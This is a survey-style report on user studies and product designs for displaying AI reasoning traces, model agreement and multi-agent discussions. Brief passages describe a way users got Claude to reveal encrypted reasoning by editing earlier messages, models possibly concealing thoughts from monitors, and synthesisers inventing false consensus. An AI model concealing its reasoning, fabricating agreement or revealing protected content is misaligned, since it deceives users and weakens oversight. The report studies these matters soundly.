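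Real models can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each of a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. For 77% of the questions, at least four-fifths of the answers were the same. The majority answer was right for 52% of those questions, compared with 48% of all questions, so strong agreement was barely a sign of correctness. Agreement was more informative for a smaller model that reasoned step by step, whose majority answer was right for 72% of high-agreement questions and 58% overall. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and current models make fewer errors.

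Models from different companies often make the same errors, which limits the benefit of using them together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The wrong answers of more accurate models matched more often, even when different companies had made the models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

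Part of this overlap comes from tempting wrong options, which might mislead independent human experts too, but the cause doesn't matter to a user counting votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent votes. Tsuchiya and Baba, by contrast, built their decision trees with a method that deliberately makes trees differ from one another. Three copies of one language model would probably improve people's decisions less than those trees did, even if the copies looked equally convincing.

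*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tests how people respond when agreement between an AI system's assessments doesn't predict whether its advice is right. In the experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from a system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

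People followed the combined advice more when they saw the two assessments agree, whether or not the advice was right, but seeing them disagree made no difference. The researchers had predicted that the breakdown would help mainly by revealing disagreement. The result is similar to Tsuchiya and Baba's table, where people treated split advice on the reoffending and dating tasks much as they treated a single adviser's, and unanimous advice had a larger effect. Agreement carries some information in most situations, so the participants' response was reasonable, but it becomes a problem when a product displays agreement between parts that would have agreed anyway.

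### Agents that hold out or change sides

Group chats can show how people react when an agent keeps objecting or gives way, which separate advice cannot. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, put 127 people in group chats with three GPT-4o agents. Each person discussed one factual claim, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and one matter of opinion, such as whether customers must always leave a tip. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100 before the chat and after each of its four rounds.

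Each of the three agents supported or opposed the participant's first answer. In one arrangement, all three opposed it throughout. In another, one opposed it and two supported it. The third arrangement began the same way as the second, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

On matters of opinion, the arrangement barely affected how far people moved. On factual claims, people moved furthest when all three agents opposed them, but this measure counts movement in either direction. The average movement towards the agents did not differ reliably between arrangements, and some people facing three opponents became more committed to their original answer. Of the 41 people facing three opponents, 19 changed sides on the factual claim at least once, compared with 11 of 43 with a lone dissenter and 16 of 43 with gradual conversion. These differences could be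 due to chance (p = .139).

Lee and Lee suggest that the lone dissenter produced a smaller but deeper change, as research on minority influence would predict. The evidence for this is weak. On factual claims, 14 of the 43 people with a lone dissenter moved only towards its view, compared with 10 of the 41 who faced three opponents. The chats were too short to show whether any change lasted. The paper reports how far people moved but not whether they ended up right. The agents opposed whatever the participant first believed, so they argued for the truth with some people and for a falsehood with others.

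How much people trusted the agents did not match how much the agents influenced them. People rated the agents as considerably more trustworthy, useful and competent when only one opposed them than when all three did. A preference for agents who agree may explain part of this difference, since the ratings averaged the dissenter with the two supportive agents, but it can't explain all of it, because the dissenter's own ratings were only slightly lower than theirs. In Lee and Lee's shorter account of the experiment, some participants dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and saw the dissenter as more independent.

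The effects were mixed when agents changed sides. On factual claims, confidence rose more among people who saw the dissenter win over the other agents than among people who saw the dissenter stay alone. One participant commented, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something." Other participants found the sudden switches confusing, or suspected that agents were switching only because others had or that somebody had orchestrated the change.

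The suspicion was justified, since the supporters changed sides because the software replaced their instructions at a fixed point in the chat, not because an argument had persuaded them. In a real debate, an agent might change its answer after another agent pointed out an arithmetic mistake, and a reader could check the correction. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people would respond to a well-explained change. It does suggest that showing a change without the reason for it can make some users more confident and others more suspicious, whether or not the new answer is better.

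### Social pressure or evidence

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tried to separate social pressure from the belief that a group is probably right. They had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The arguments were the same however many agents presented them. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other.

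When three agents opposed participants, the participants' opinions moved 0.51 points towards the agents' on a six-point scale. When a single agent made the same arguments, opinions moved 0.16 points away from the agent's. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that five opponents felt coercive and provoked resistance. When the agents supported participants, five strengthened existing views more than three did, but neither number had a significantly different effect from a single agent.

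People reported more pressure to agree with five agents than with one, but they did not report being more influenced by the agents as a source of accurate information. Song and colleagues conclude that agreement among agents creates social pressure without seeming like evidence, perhaps because people see the agents as one system repeating itself. Some of the pressure came from how the chat presented the agreement. A host agent pointed out that the others agreed, and two participants said this made them feel like outsiders.

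Tsuchiya and Baba disagree with that conclusion. They argue that people do treat agreement as evidence when a question has a right answer. Their prediction questions had right answers, unlike Song and colleagues' topics. Some of their participants said they followed the majority because it seemed more likely to be correct. In two of the groups with several advisers, people who considered the AI more intelligent also switched to its answer more often. These correlations are weak support because only three of the 18 tested were significant, and about one would be expected by chance.

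A second experiment supports their view better. Tsuchiya and Baba gave the three advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone, and this changed neither accuracy nor any measure of reliance. If social pressure were the main reason people followed the panel, making it more human should have made people follow it more. Lee and Lee's results also fit this view, because the arrangement of the agents mattered for factual claims but hardly at all for opinions.

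The conflict is not fully resolved. Song and colleagues found that the number of agents affected opinions on the video-game topic but not on self-driving cars. Lee and Lee always used three agents, so they could not test for this effect. For an assistant that answers factual questions, Tsuchiya and Baba's account is more relevant, and it makes the overlap between models the larger concern. People may notice when they feel pressured, but they have no reason to hesitate if they mistake repetition for independent confirmation.

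### When one adviser agrees with the user

Disagreement among agents can also lead a user to keep a wrong answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer and then saw guesses from two AI systems, with explanations and confidence scores. Different people had built the systems, using various models and methods, so the disagreements were real rather than staged. Teams working with the AI systems did better than either the people or the systems alone.

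Their judgement was much worse when one system repeated the team's wrong answer: teams then failed to adopt a correct answer from the other system 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But the wrong answer also had two votes to one, so a team that simply followed the majority would have kept it too. When people and AI disagreed, choosing the answer with the higher confidence score worked hardly better than chance.

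Tsuchiya and Baba's income task showed the same effect. A split panel made people more likely to keep their answer, whether it was correct or wrong. They kept wrong answers in 54% of cases when the panel was split, compared with 10% when it was unanimous. Among the quiz teams, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

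## User studies of interfaces for following agents' discussions

In the experiments on agreement and disagreement, the researchers controlled what the agents said or kept them apart. Other researchers have built prototypes in which agents read and answer one another, and have tested ways of showing the exchange to users. An interface can show it as a running transcript, rearrange it into a structured view of who claimed what, or replace it with a written synthesis. People generally find structured views easier to follow than transcripts, but there is little evidence that structured views improve their decisions.

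### Finding the disagreement

Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Within the MDT Room*, first asked eight clinicians to try an existing system in which specialist agents debate the diagnosis of a rare disease. All eight had trouble tracking what each agent had concluded and on what evidence. Seven said disagreement between agents was worth knowing about but hard to spot. One remarked that in a real meeting a dissenting colleague interrupts, but the agents' conflicting views appeared in adjacent paragraphs that looked the same.

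The researchers then built MDTRoom, named after the multidisciplinary team meetings at which hospital specialists discuss a case. The clinician describes a patient and chooses which specialist agents take part, and the agents debate in rounds. Three panels show the debate:

- The evidence panel lists the patient's symptoms, test results and scans. Badges on each item show which agents relied on it and for which diagnosis. If two agents use the same item to support different diagnoses, the software marks a conflict.
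- The discussion panel has a card for each agent in each round, with its current diagnosis and a note if it has changed its mind.
- The conflict view lists unresolved and resolved disagreements separately, with links to the disputed evidence. A summary of the consensus sits below them.

The clinician can also select a test result, write a correction and send it to one agent without involving the others.

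Twelve people with clinical backgrounds, ten of them under 30, each worked through two cases, one with MDTRoom and the other with a plain transcript. Both interfaces used the same model and agent set-up. Afterwards, participants gave ratings from 1 to 7.

| | Transcript | MDTRoom | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the overall reasoning | 4.75 | 5.33 | .250 |
| Could follow how agents' opinions changed | 3.75 | 6.17 | < .001 |
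| Could see why conflicts arose and which remained | 3.25 | 5.58 | .004 |
| Could correct one agent without restarting | 3.67 | 5.83 | .004 |
| Confident in the diagnosis | 5.42 | 5.67 | .531 |
| Mental demand (NASA-TLX) | 5.42 | 3.83 | .015 |
| Frustration (NASA-TLX) | 2.83 | 1.58 | .016 |

MDTRoom did best on the things its panels display directly. The rating for correcting one agent largely reflects a difference in features, since people using the transcript version could not send feedback to a single agent. On the broader questions about the overall reasoning and the diagnosis, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The other four NASA-TLX scales, including effort and time pressure, did not differ significantly either. The study did not report whether people reached the right diagnosis more often with MDTRoom.

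In interviews, six participants said the conflicts marked in the conflict view drew their attention to ambiguous findings, such as a bone marrow biopsy, that made the case difficult. Nine said that with MDTRoom they started from the disputed data and judged it themselves before opening the agents' reasoning, whereas with the transcript they read the agents' arguments first and then looked for the data behind them. Starting from the data might also protect people from conforming to a majority of agents, though the study did not test this.

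### Faster, but no more accurate

In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured users' performance as well as their opinions. Their software merges equivalent steps from 12 reasoning traces, written independently by four models, into one graph and labels each step with the number of traces that contain it. One tax-law question asked whether Alice counted as Bob's relative under a rule about the children of a taxpayer's siblings. Eight traces answered no because they took Alice to be the taxpayer. The other four correctly reasoned that she was the daughter of Bob's brother. The graph shows readers the assumption behind this split, which they can check in a few seconds, while a vote tally shows only that the correct answer lost eight to four.

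Eighteen student volunteers each saw six explanations, two in each of three formats. For each, they had to find the central step behind the majority's answer and the step where the competing answers diverged.

| | Debate transcript | Vote tally with all 12 traces | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps identified correctly | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Median time per question | 4.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
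| Median effort, from 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred the graph. It saved about a minute compared with the transcript, but people identified the steps about equally well in every format. Two explanations per person in each format are too few to rule out a moderate difference in accuracy. The comparison also can't separate the effects of layout and content, because the graph came from independent traces and the transcript from a debate. Parulekar and colleagues also warn that a step gains weight when several models make the same mistake.

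*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar result for a team of agents that carries out tasks on a computer. With a redesigned overview of the agents' work, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully better at judging whether the work was correct. The extra confidence is a drawback if it leads people to stop checking sooner. Visualisations of a single trace also reduced effort without helping people judge the answer.

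Structure seems to reduce workload when the user is looking for a fault. *DiLLS* (2026) gave people who diagnose failures in multi-agent systems layered summaries showing which actions had succeeded, failed or never started, and they reported less workload than with a baseline tool. But in *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), a study of a single coding assistant, people who had a graph of the project reported higher mental demand, though less effort, than people who had only the chat. Their trust was also slightly lower, with a median of 17 out of 20 compared with 18.

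### Letting users steer the discussion

Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectra*, built a forum where users can redirect agents' discussions as well as follow them. Agents with different research backgrounds discuss a user's proposal. The user can call a particular agent into a thread by name, ask an agent to agree, disagree or pose a question, and start a new thread from any reply. A map of the discussion labels each contribution as an issue, claim, support, rebuttal or question.

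Eighteen students and researchers each developed one proposal with the forum and another in a group chat, where they could not choose which agents answered. They made an average of 5.35 revisions with the forum and 2.19 with the chat. After the agents asked for more measurements, one participant who was planning a study of negotiation added a count of the turns before someone conceded. GPT-5 rated the proposals on a seven-point scale. Clarity improved by 0.87 points with the forum and 0.39 with the chat, and feasibility improved by 0.56 and 0.23. The overall improvement did not differ significantly between the two.

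Liu and colleagues also conclude that the forum enhanced critical thinking. When they sorted participants' messages by purpose, 12.5% of those in the forum explored alternatives, compared with 1.6% in the chat, and 15.6% concerned methods, compared with 4.8%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the revisions. Participants wrote only 51 forum replies in total, and a forum encourages people to answer arguments, whereas a chat box encourages them to ask for information. Unlike the forum agents, the chat agents were not instructed to rebut and question one another, so the benefit may have come as much from livelier agents as from the interface. Several participants did value the agents' disagreements, and one said of agents that keep agreeing, "I didn't really learn anything new".

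*DocuTeam* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) puts the discussion inside the document the user is writing. The user drags agents onto a paragraph and asks them for ideas, a discussion or an evaluation. Agents can also start a discussion themselves. When the user pauses after an edit, at least three agents each score from 0 to 1 how much the passage needs discussing, and a discussion opens if the average exceeds 0.75. Users can add or remove agents, answer their questions and drag a suggestion into the text.

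Twenty people improved two event plans, one with DocuTeam and one with the same discussion software in a side panel. Two event planners then scored the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had produced them. DocuTeam's plans scored higher for specificity (3.25 against 2.28), novelty (3.20 against 2.68) and relevance (3.30 against 2.78), but workability hardly differed. Because four measures were tested, only the specificity result (p = .001) is strong, while novelty and relevance just passed the usual threshold for significance. Participants also sent about half as many messages to steer the agents with DocuTeam (2.7 against 5.0).

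People were no more confident in the better plans (4.35 out of 7 against 4.40). Some participants explained that the agents had contradicted their ideas or raised more issues than they could organise. This is the reverse of the result for the overview that made people more confident but no more accurate, and it is a reason not to judge a display of disagreement by how confident its users feel.

Neither system measurably changed workload. Perspectra's users rated mental demand at 3.89 with the forum and 3.94 with the chat. Overall workload was higher with DocuTeam than with the side panel (4.65 vs. 4.26), but the difference was not significant (p = .169). Lee and colleagues suggest that people spent less effort directing the agents but more keeping up with them, so the two effects cancelled out. Some users called the activity overwhelming at first.

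In a design workshop before the study, all five groups asked for summaries of the discussions. But when participants in the study had such summaries, all but two barely read them, because they wanted to see how the argument unfolded.

### Showing what an agent could have done

A debate shows alternatives only if some agent argues for them. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested a display that shows alternatives without a debate. An agent analysing data has to make choices that the user never specified, such as which other variables to account for, and different defensible choices can give opposite results. The display shows several analyses side by side, with each result above a grid of the choices that led to it.

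The researchers preregistered the study, recording their predictions in advance. Each of 48 people considered two questions: whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and whether a group's relative size affects its chances in fights between capuchin monkeys. For each question, they gave an estimate, looked at analysis they were told was AI-generated, and gave a second estimate. For one question, the researchers showed them a single analysis, chosen because its result was the highest or lowest available. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses, including those with the highest, lowest and middle results.

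The main measure was the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between their first estimate and the result shown. Someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 30 and finishes at 25 gives it a weight of 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. Showing several analyses lowered the weight on an extreme result by 0.28 on average, which would change that person's final estimate from 25 to about 19. The table gives the effects of showing several analyses instead of one, in standard deviations.

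| | Effect | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.63 | −0.99 to −0.24 |
| Distance of final estimate from the middle result | −0.38 | −0.76 to 0.00 |
| Width of the range people thought plausible | 0.09 | −0.23 to 0.39 |
| Time spent looking | 0.96 | 0.68 to 1.25 |
| Intrinsic load | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| Extraneous load | 0.31 | −0.06 to 0.67 |
| Germane load | 0.17 | −0.17 to 0.50 |

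Participants took about 138 seconds longer, and their intrinsic load was about two-thirds of a point higher on a nine-point scale. The paper calls the increase in load very large, but it uses a scale designed for correlations, and a difference of 0.40 standard deviations is usually considered small to moderate. Some increase was unavoidable, because the question is harder once a person knows that reasonable analyses disagree.

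The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary use, because an agent's single result will often lie near the middle of the possible results, leaving less for the alternatives to correct. People seem to have moved their estimates towards the middle but, oddly, hardly widened the range they considered plausible, even after seeing results that pointed in opposite directions. Showing nine analyses instead of three had no clear further effect.

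The strongest argument for the display is that most participants did not think of alternatives without prompting. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative variable or model. With only a transcript of the agent's work, readers have to think of the alternatives themselves.

### Syntheses that invent agreement

A written synthesis is the shortest way to report a discussion, but it can report an agreement that never happened. Suppose a city can afford to protect either its hospital or its water plant from a flood, and two agents end their debate still opposed. A synthesis might read, "The committee favours a balanced, phased approach to both sites." This sounds reasonable, but neither agent proposed it and the city cannot afford to protect both.

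*Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) studied this problem with simulated crisis committees that had a fixed budget. In the first drafts of the syntheses, the debate record supported an average of only 28.8% of sentences when conflict was severe and 18.3% when it was mild. These figures overstate the problem for systems in general, because the researchers told the model to seek consensus and gave it no way to report that there was none. Deadlock alone does not explain the unsupported sentences, since they were more common in the milder debates.

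Their remedy, the Active Provenance Gate, works in steps:

1. One model drafts the synthesis.
2. A stronger model checks each sentence against the record and lists those without support.
3. The first model revises the draft, within a limit of three attempts.
4. If less than 95% of the sentences have support at the end, the software withholds the synthesis and issues a report of the unresolved claims and their sources.

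Revision raised the average share to 0.617 under severe conflict and 0.586 under mild conflict, but the gate still rejected 75% of the syntheses under severe conflict and 60% under mild conflict. A user would therefore often get a report of failure even when the agents disagreed only mildly. The checker also needs to be good, since the drafting model approved 85.6% of the unsafe compromises when it checked compromises like its own. Masłowski and Chudziak did not compare the stronger checker's verdicts with human ones.

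Thirty-three people then saw the debate records along with two reports on each, one from an ordinary synthesiser and one from the gate. In a deadlocked case, they gave the report that described the disagreement an average trust rating of 3.27 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for the report that invented a compromise (p = .004). About three-quarters judged the gate's report more faithful to the evidence, even though two-thirds found the ordinary synthesiser's reports more fluent and diplomatic. In a second case, about allocating energy, trust in the two reports was similar.

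This suggests that users do not always think less of an assistant for admitting that it has no agreed answer. But the participants could see the debate, so they could tell that the compromise was invented. Users who see only the synthesis cannot compare it with the debate, and may be persuaded by its fluency. The result also comes from a single deadlocked case, and a rating of 3.27 is only slightly above the middle of the scale.

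### The missing comparison with a plain answer

Most of these studies compared one display of several agents with another. Lee and colleagues chose such a baseline because earlier work had already found advantages for several agents over one, and they wanted a harder test of their interface. This comparison is reasonable for testing an interface, but it doesn't help a designer decide whether to show the discussion at all. A structured view may only save readers effort that the transcript created. Reading the graph in *Reasoning Consensus* took a minute less than reading the debate, but reading the answer alone would have taken a few seconds. Even the single analysis in *Agentic Path Maps* came with its code and an explanation of each choice.

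The participants were also unusually willing to read. Liu and colleagues told theirs to use every feature at least once, and Kuai and colleagues encouraged theirs to think aloud, which makes skimming difficult. Outside a study, someone with a routine question can ignore the agents' discussion entirely. Kuai and colleagues accept that clinicians with ordinary cases may prefer a concise recommendation, and some of Perspectra's users preferred the group chat for quick questions.

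Each team tested a system it had designed. Participants can usually tell which version is new, and some will rate it generously out of politeness. All 12 of MDTRoom's users preferred it, but this is weaker evidence than if independent researchers had run the study. Blind scoring of the plans protected DocuTeam's main result from this bias. Preregistration limited how freely Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues could choose what to report, although they departed from their plan by removing extreme values of the weight of advice.

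Because most participants used both versions, even a study of 12 or 20 people can detect a large difference in how easy the versions feel to use. A study that small cannot show that two workloads are equal, or that a display prevents a mistake that one user in twenty would make. For a display meant to catch occasional errors, measuring whether it prevents mistakes is more important, and would take hundreds of people judging a mixture of right and wrong answers, in some cases with no discussion to read.

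## What products show and what builders and users report

Unlike the researchers who tested prototypes, companies have to choose a display for everyone who uses a product, and they also consider cost, safety and competitors. Their choices and customers' complaints point to considerations that the experiments left out, but can't show whether a display improves decisions.

### What the main products showed at the end of 2026

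Companies offer their models through apps and an API, which lets developers' programs send questions to a model and receive its answers. The table lists the main arrangements.

| | Raw trace | What people could read instead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude app | Hidden | A summary, in a section the user can open |
| Claude API | Hidden | A summary if the developer asks for one |
| Gemini API | Hidden | A summary if the developer asks for one |
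| OpenAI API | Hidden | A summary if the developer asks for one |
| DeepSeek R1, run from its published weights | Visible | No substitute necessary |

Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* describes the display in the Claude app. While the model works, the user sees the word "Thinking" and a timer. The user can open a section above the answer to read a summary. Occasionally, Anthropic's safety systems flag content as potentially harmful, and the summary breaks off with a notice that the rest is unavailable.

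Anthropic's *Thinking* sets out the rules for developers. They can get a summary of Claude's reasoning, written by a different model, but no setting returns the raw trace. On current models, the API sends no reasoning text unless the developer requests it. Leaving out the summary makes the answer start sooner but costs the same, because Anthropic charges for every token of the hidden trace. Several Claude models may refuse a request to repeat their reasoning in the answer.

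A summary can still contain everything a reader needs. In Anthropic's example, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary keeps all three divisions:

> 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
>
> 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
>
> 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last divisor is 21, which is the answer, and a reader can check each line in seconds. The summary of the integral from the Indian engineering examination left out every calculation. Both texts are summaries, so users can't tell from that label alone whether they can check the answer.

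Google's reasoning steps similarly each come with an encrypted record and sometimes a summary, according to *Gemini가 생각 중*, the Korean edition of its developer guide. OpenAI lets developers choose a "concise" or "detailed" summary, or leave the choice to the system. According to *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the concise option returned nothing for three models. A panel may therefore be empty even when the model has reasoned.

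Anyone who runs a model from its published weights can read the whole trace. A developer's blog post, *What is reasoning*, describes such traces as long and confusing, and calls this a good reason to keep them separate from the answer.

Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT can start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and add more findings afterwards, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). This shortens the wait, but a user who acts on the first paragraph may miss a later finding that would have changed their mind.

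### From hidden traces to open ones and back

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and set the pattern of showing users a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the raw trace. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains why. For safety, the company wanted to be able to monitor traces for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. This required letting the model write freely, so OpenAI could not train the trace to follow its policies or please users. But a trace without that training might contain material that the company didn't want users to see, so it hid the raw trace. It also tried to teach the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

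The argument holds only if the trace is faithful and legible, as OpenAI acknowledged. It is also a stronger reason to withhold raw traces from the general public than from developers testing a product. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and conceded that the decision had disadvantages.

The programmer Simon Willison objected the same day in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024). He pointed out that developers would pay for reasoning tokens they could not read, and that OpenAI suggested allowing for about 25,000 of them on suitable questions. He called hiding the tokens "a big step backwards" for anyone who needs to know how a model handled a complex prompt.

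In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and showed its full reasoning traces to all users. The essay *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) describes this as a hugely popular feature that put pressure on Western developers. On 6 February, OpenAI began showing free and paying users more of o3-mini's reasoning steps. TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025) attributes the change to pressure from rivals including DeepSeek, and OpenAI's spokesperson said it would make the model easier to understand. In June, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* still listed OpenAI among the companies that provided only summaries.

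Anthropic went further that month and displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace in raw form. In Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), the company argued that this would help people understand and check answers, and noted that its researchers had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to look for deception. It also listed drawbacks:

- The trace sounded colder than Claude's answers and could contain half-baked or misleading thoughts.
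- It might not report what had actually determined the answer.
- Attackers might use it to find ways around the model's safeguards.
- More speculatively, a model that learned in training that its thoughts would be on display might start to conceal some of them.

Anthropic called its display of Claude's thinking a research preview and said it would reconsider the display for later models. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the Claude 4 models show summaries instead, which the company said would prevent misuse.

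### Developers' objections to summaries

Google made a similar change in May 2025 in AI Studio, its website where developers can try Gemini models. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Ji_LingXuan complained that the new summaries lacked the depth of the old traces, which had helped with debugging prompts and understanding results. The post received 107 likes, and dozens of replies gave further reasons for the complaint.

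One developer used the traces to confirm that Gemini was following custom instructions, and cancelled a subscription when the traces disappeared. Another used them to see how the model had interpreted a request, so they could correct misreadings directly without guessing. Others liked the traces' bluntness, because they might read in a trace that they were wrong while the answer stayed polite. One developer objected that customers could no longer check how many tokens Google had billed them for.

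A better summary could meet some of these needs. A sentence or two on how the model interpreted the request would let a developer catch a misreading. The bluntness would be more useful in the answer itself, where everyone would see it. But no summary lets customers count the tokens they are billed for, and a developer looking for an unexpected fault can't say beforehand which details the summariser should keep.

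The main reply on Google's *Massive Regression* thread came from Logan Kilpatrick, whom Tech Issues Today describes as a product lead for AI Studio and the Gemini API. Kilpatrick accepted that developers had good uses for raw traces and said complex systems might eventually require them. Kilpatrick thought summaries were better for the Gemini app, which Google was building as a general assistant, because a "very small" share of its users read the thoughts. Other Google staff conceded that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for debugging and checking Gemini's assumptions.

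A few people in the thread also thought Gemini's answers had become worse. Kilpatrick replied that the summaries were cosmetic and that the model still reasoned in full, but also acknowledged many reports that a recent version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on certain tasks. The complaints may have reflected that decline, or people may have thought less of the answers once they could no longer see the reasoning. The thread isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because the new version and the summaries reached users within a few weeks of each other.

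### Watching an agent at work

Developers who use coding agents have another reason to look at the reasoning, because if they spot a mistake they can stop the agent before it wastes an hour. In early 2026, Anthropic condensed the display of its coding agent, Claude Code, which runs in a terminal (a text-only window). Developers then saw a count such as "Read 4 files" instead of the names of the files Claude had read.

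Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, defended this as progressive disclosure. When Claude Code launched, it could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going off track. By 2026 it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes days, and users complained of too much output. Anthropic had tested the new display internally for over a month and found that most users preferred it, but Cherny admitted that it had "missed the mark" for some.

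Those users wanted the file names back. One worked on a large business codebase where files containing the word "payment" could belong to unrelated parts of the system. He or she wanted to see within three seconds whether Claude was looking in the right place. Another asked how it helped anyone to know that Claude had read two files. Anthropic changed its "verbose" mode to show the names, but several people replied that they didn't want a special mode for one short line.

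That line recorded an action rather than reasoning. A developer who knows the codebase can recognise a wrong file at a glance, without reading an argument or relying on the model's explanation of what it did. People in the experiments also did better when they could compare the assistant's steps with something they already had.

Cherny later confirmed that Claude Code also hid the reasoning itself by default, "since most people don't look at it". As Cherny explained, leaving out the summaries also made the tool respond faster, and users could restore them with a setting. Some of the replies described how people had used the text:

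- One person stopped Claude when its thinking went in the wrong direction, but more often read it after a failure, to work out what to change before trying again.
- Another often noticed, while reading, that they had left an instruction out of their own request.
- A third had written software that watched for warning phrases. If Claude described a fix as "pragmatic", the software interrupted and demanded the correct fix.

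The first and third uses depend on faithfulness, but the second doesn't, because the reader learns about the request rather than the model. Another user had often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then take the right action. Interrupting it in those cases would only have caused delay.

### Reasons to collapse and reasons to withhold

Companies' reasons for hiding traces support different design choices. Readability is a reason to put the trace behind a button, where the few who want it can find it. Speed is a reason not to generate a summary until somebody asks. Neither is a reason to refuse the raw text to a developer who requests it. Companies defend that refusal by citing safety and the risk of copying.

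The copying concern is about distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A trace is useful for this because it shows the method as well as the result. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how the company tries to prevent it. In a long conversation, the developer's program receives Claude's reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Some people found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing earlier messages. On its newest models, Anthropic now rejects a conversation if anyone has altered the text before an encrypted block, unless the developer agrees to drop the block.

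Anthropic also warns that a copied model may gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. It has a commercial interest in preventing copies too, as OpenAI openly said of its own decision. Whatever the motive, a company that sends raw traces to thousands of honest developers can't easily keep them from a competitor who has opened thousands of fake accounts.

Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for people to inspect their own work. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the logs on a personal computer and finding a 600-character encrypted signature in place of the reasoning. In *Fable 5 as an agent*, developers complained that when they used Claude Fable 5 through Amazon's Bedrock service, even its brief remarks between actions were summarized, and only the final message was certain to be the model's original text.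 Anthropic has since begun testing an option that returns some models' progress updates as readable text while keeping the reasoning hidden.

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes a compromise in which businesses using AI for critical work would get full traces, researchers would get enough to test them, and regulators could audit decisions. This would answer most of the developers' objections, but each company would have to decide whom to trust with the traces.

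### Several agents in one product

The October 2026 update to GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT's option for difficult tasks, let it run several agents at once. Users can follow the agents' progress in the conversation and open each completed task to see what an agent did. Because the agents divide the job, users see a record of their work rather than a debate between them. If two agents researched different suppliers, for example, a user could check each search, but the display might not include any challenge to using price as the basis for comparison.

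Users of such a product may also need to know how the agents' actions affected one another. *Designing The Internet of Agents* (Scibelli, Gonzalez Papaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel planner in which one agent books a hotel, a second cancels it for a cheaper one, and a third schedules meetings around the first booking. Each agent has done its own job, so a user who sees three separate reports of completed tasks might not notice that the meetings were planned around a cancelled booking.

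Scibelli and colleagues' framework, developed at the technology company Cisco, would show users the agents' plan and its assumptions before the agents act. While the agents weigh options, it would show the trade-offs and the agents' confidence. It would present disagreements with a way to resolve them, and completed actions with a log and an undo button. The framework is a set of design principles that draws on discussions with more than 40 experts, not on an experiment comparing displays.

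### What builders would show, and to whom

For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company about transparency. Eight had technical jobs such as software development, and five worked in roles such as design and product management. All 13 had built a multi-agent tool and used it at work.

The participants wanted developers to see nearly everything. When a system of several agents fails, the agent that gives the wrong answer may have received bad information from another. One participant wanted to know what information each agent had whenever it made a decision, "because that's where some corruption could happen." Another wanted a log of what information the agents fetched, why they chose a particular tool, and what they passed to one another.

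They wanted to show users much less. Several favoured a plain account of what the system was for and how well it worked, and two wanted it to state what the system could not do, which products seldom mention. One thought it was too early to show ordinary users the inner workings of multi-agent systems. Those who did want to show the agents' exchanges disagreed about how. One participant would have used a group chat if the agents conversed and a diagram if they passed work along a fixed route. Another said that agents talking to each other was not a reason to give people a chat window.

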